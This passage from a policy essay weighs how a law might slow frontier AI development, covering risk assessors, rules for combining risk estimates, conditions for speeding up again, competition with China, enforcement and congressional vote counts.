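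The law would also need to name the assessors, or the body that appoints them, and give them a right of entry. Anthropic let METR's evaluators into the company voluntarily. As commenters on the AI Futures Project post observed, a company can withdraw such access when the findings start to matter, whereas a bank can't turn away its examiners. If a company refused to hand over data, the law could require it by default to stop training until it did.

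Assessors will often disagree, so the rule for combining their estimates could decide the outcome. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.8% and 5%. The average is 2%, twice the cap, but the middle estimate is 0.8%, which is below it. If officials removed the assessor with the highest estimate, the average would fall to 0.5%. Congress would therefore have to set the method and the assessors' terms of office in advance. It could also bar a company from starting a larger training run when estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, until the assessors have published their reasons.

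The conditions for speeding up again need as much care, because a company or government may want to do so for two different reasons. One is that the work has become safer. In that case, a law could require assessed risk to stay below the cap for three consecutive months, on tests chosen before the slowdown began. The other is that a rival is catching up. The AI Futures Project would let American companies accelerate if Chinese dominance became imminent, but does not define "imminent", so any impressive Chinese model could serve as an excuse. Congress could choose a published index of AI capability and allow faster work only if the index showed that the American lead had fallen below, say, three months and the president signed a public finding to that effect. Without such terms, the condition would be as open to interpretation as the "compelling new evidence" that English ministers required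 before they would allow fracking.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Everyone could see whether Congress had passed such rules, but it could meet the condition with a weak law, and the pause would then end even though the models were no safer.

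### Whether pacing is premature

Some sceptics think the evidence does not yet justify a slowdown. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, accept that AI is moving quickly towards automating its own research, but are less sure how much this will speed up progress or create severe risks. They are also unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, partly because governments may regulate badly. A slowdown would also delay useful discoveries. Amodei, who supports a slowdown, has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

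Fist and colleagues would first define the thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want preparations to start now because this kind of pacing will be impossible without them. LawAI likewise argues that building capable institutions will take years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists to start. Fist and colleagues' position is closer to the AI Futures Project's than it first appears. The project's staff disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today, but they all support a moderate trial, such as reserving 5–20% of computing power for safety research.

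The harder objection is that an American law would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by about four to eight months. It replies that China makes much of its progress by training models on the outputs of American ones and using methods that American companies discovered, so slower American progress would slow China too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether. It adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from state hackers, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also rejects the idea that dismantling safety rules to win the race makes a country more secure.

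These arguments support a short slowdown better than a long one. China's dependence on American work could shrink, and the AI Futures Project itself thinks the United States could gain only about a year by acting alone. An agreement with China could last much longer, but only if inspectors could find hidden data centres.

Pacing may also be hard to enforce domestically. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require it today with little preparation. One commenter replied that no existing statute mentions limits on computing power or capability, and that courts would probably reject stretching emergency economic powers to cover them. Officials used export controls to suspend a model in June, but controlling how every leading company uses its chips would be a much larger step.

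A new law would have to survive President Trump's opposition. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks narrower measures could win that much support, such as requiring companies to be able to stop foreign governments from stealing their models before training more powerful ones. This requirement would also pace AI development, and professional hackers could test whether a company had met it by trying to steal a model.
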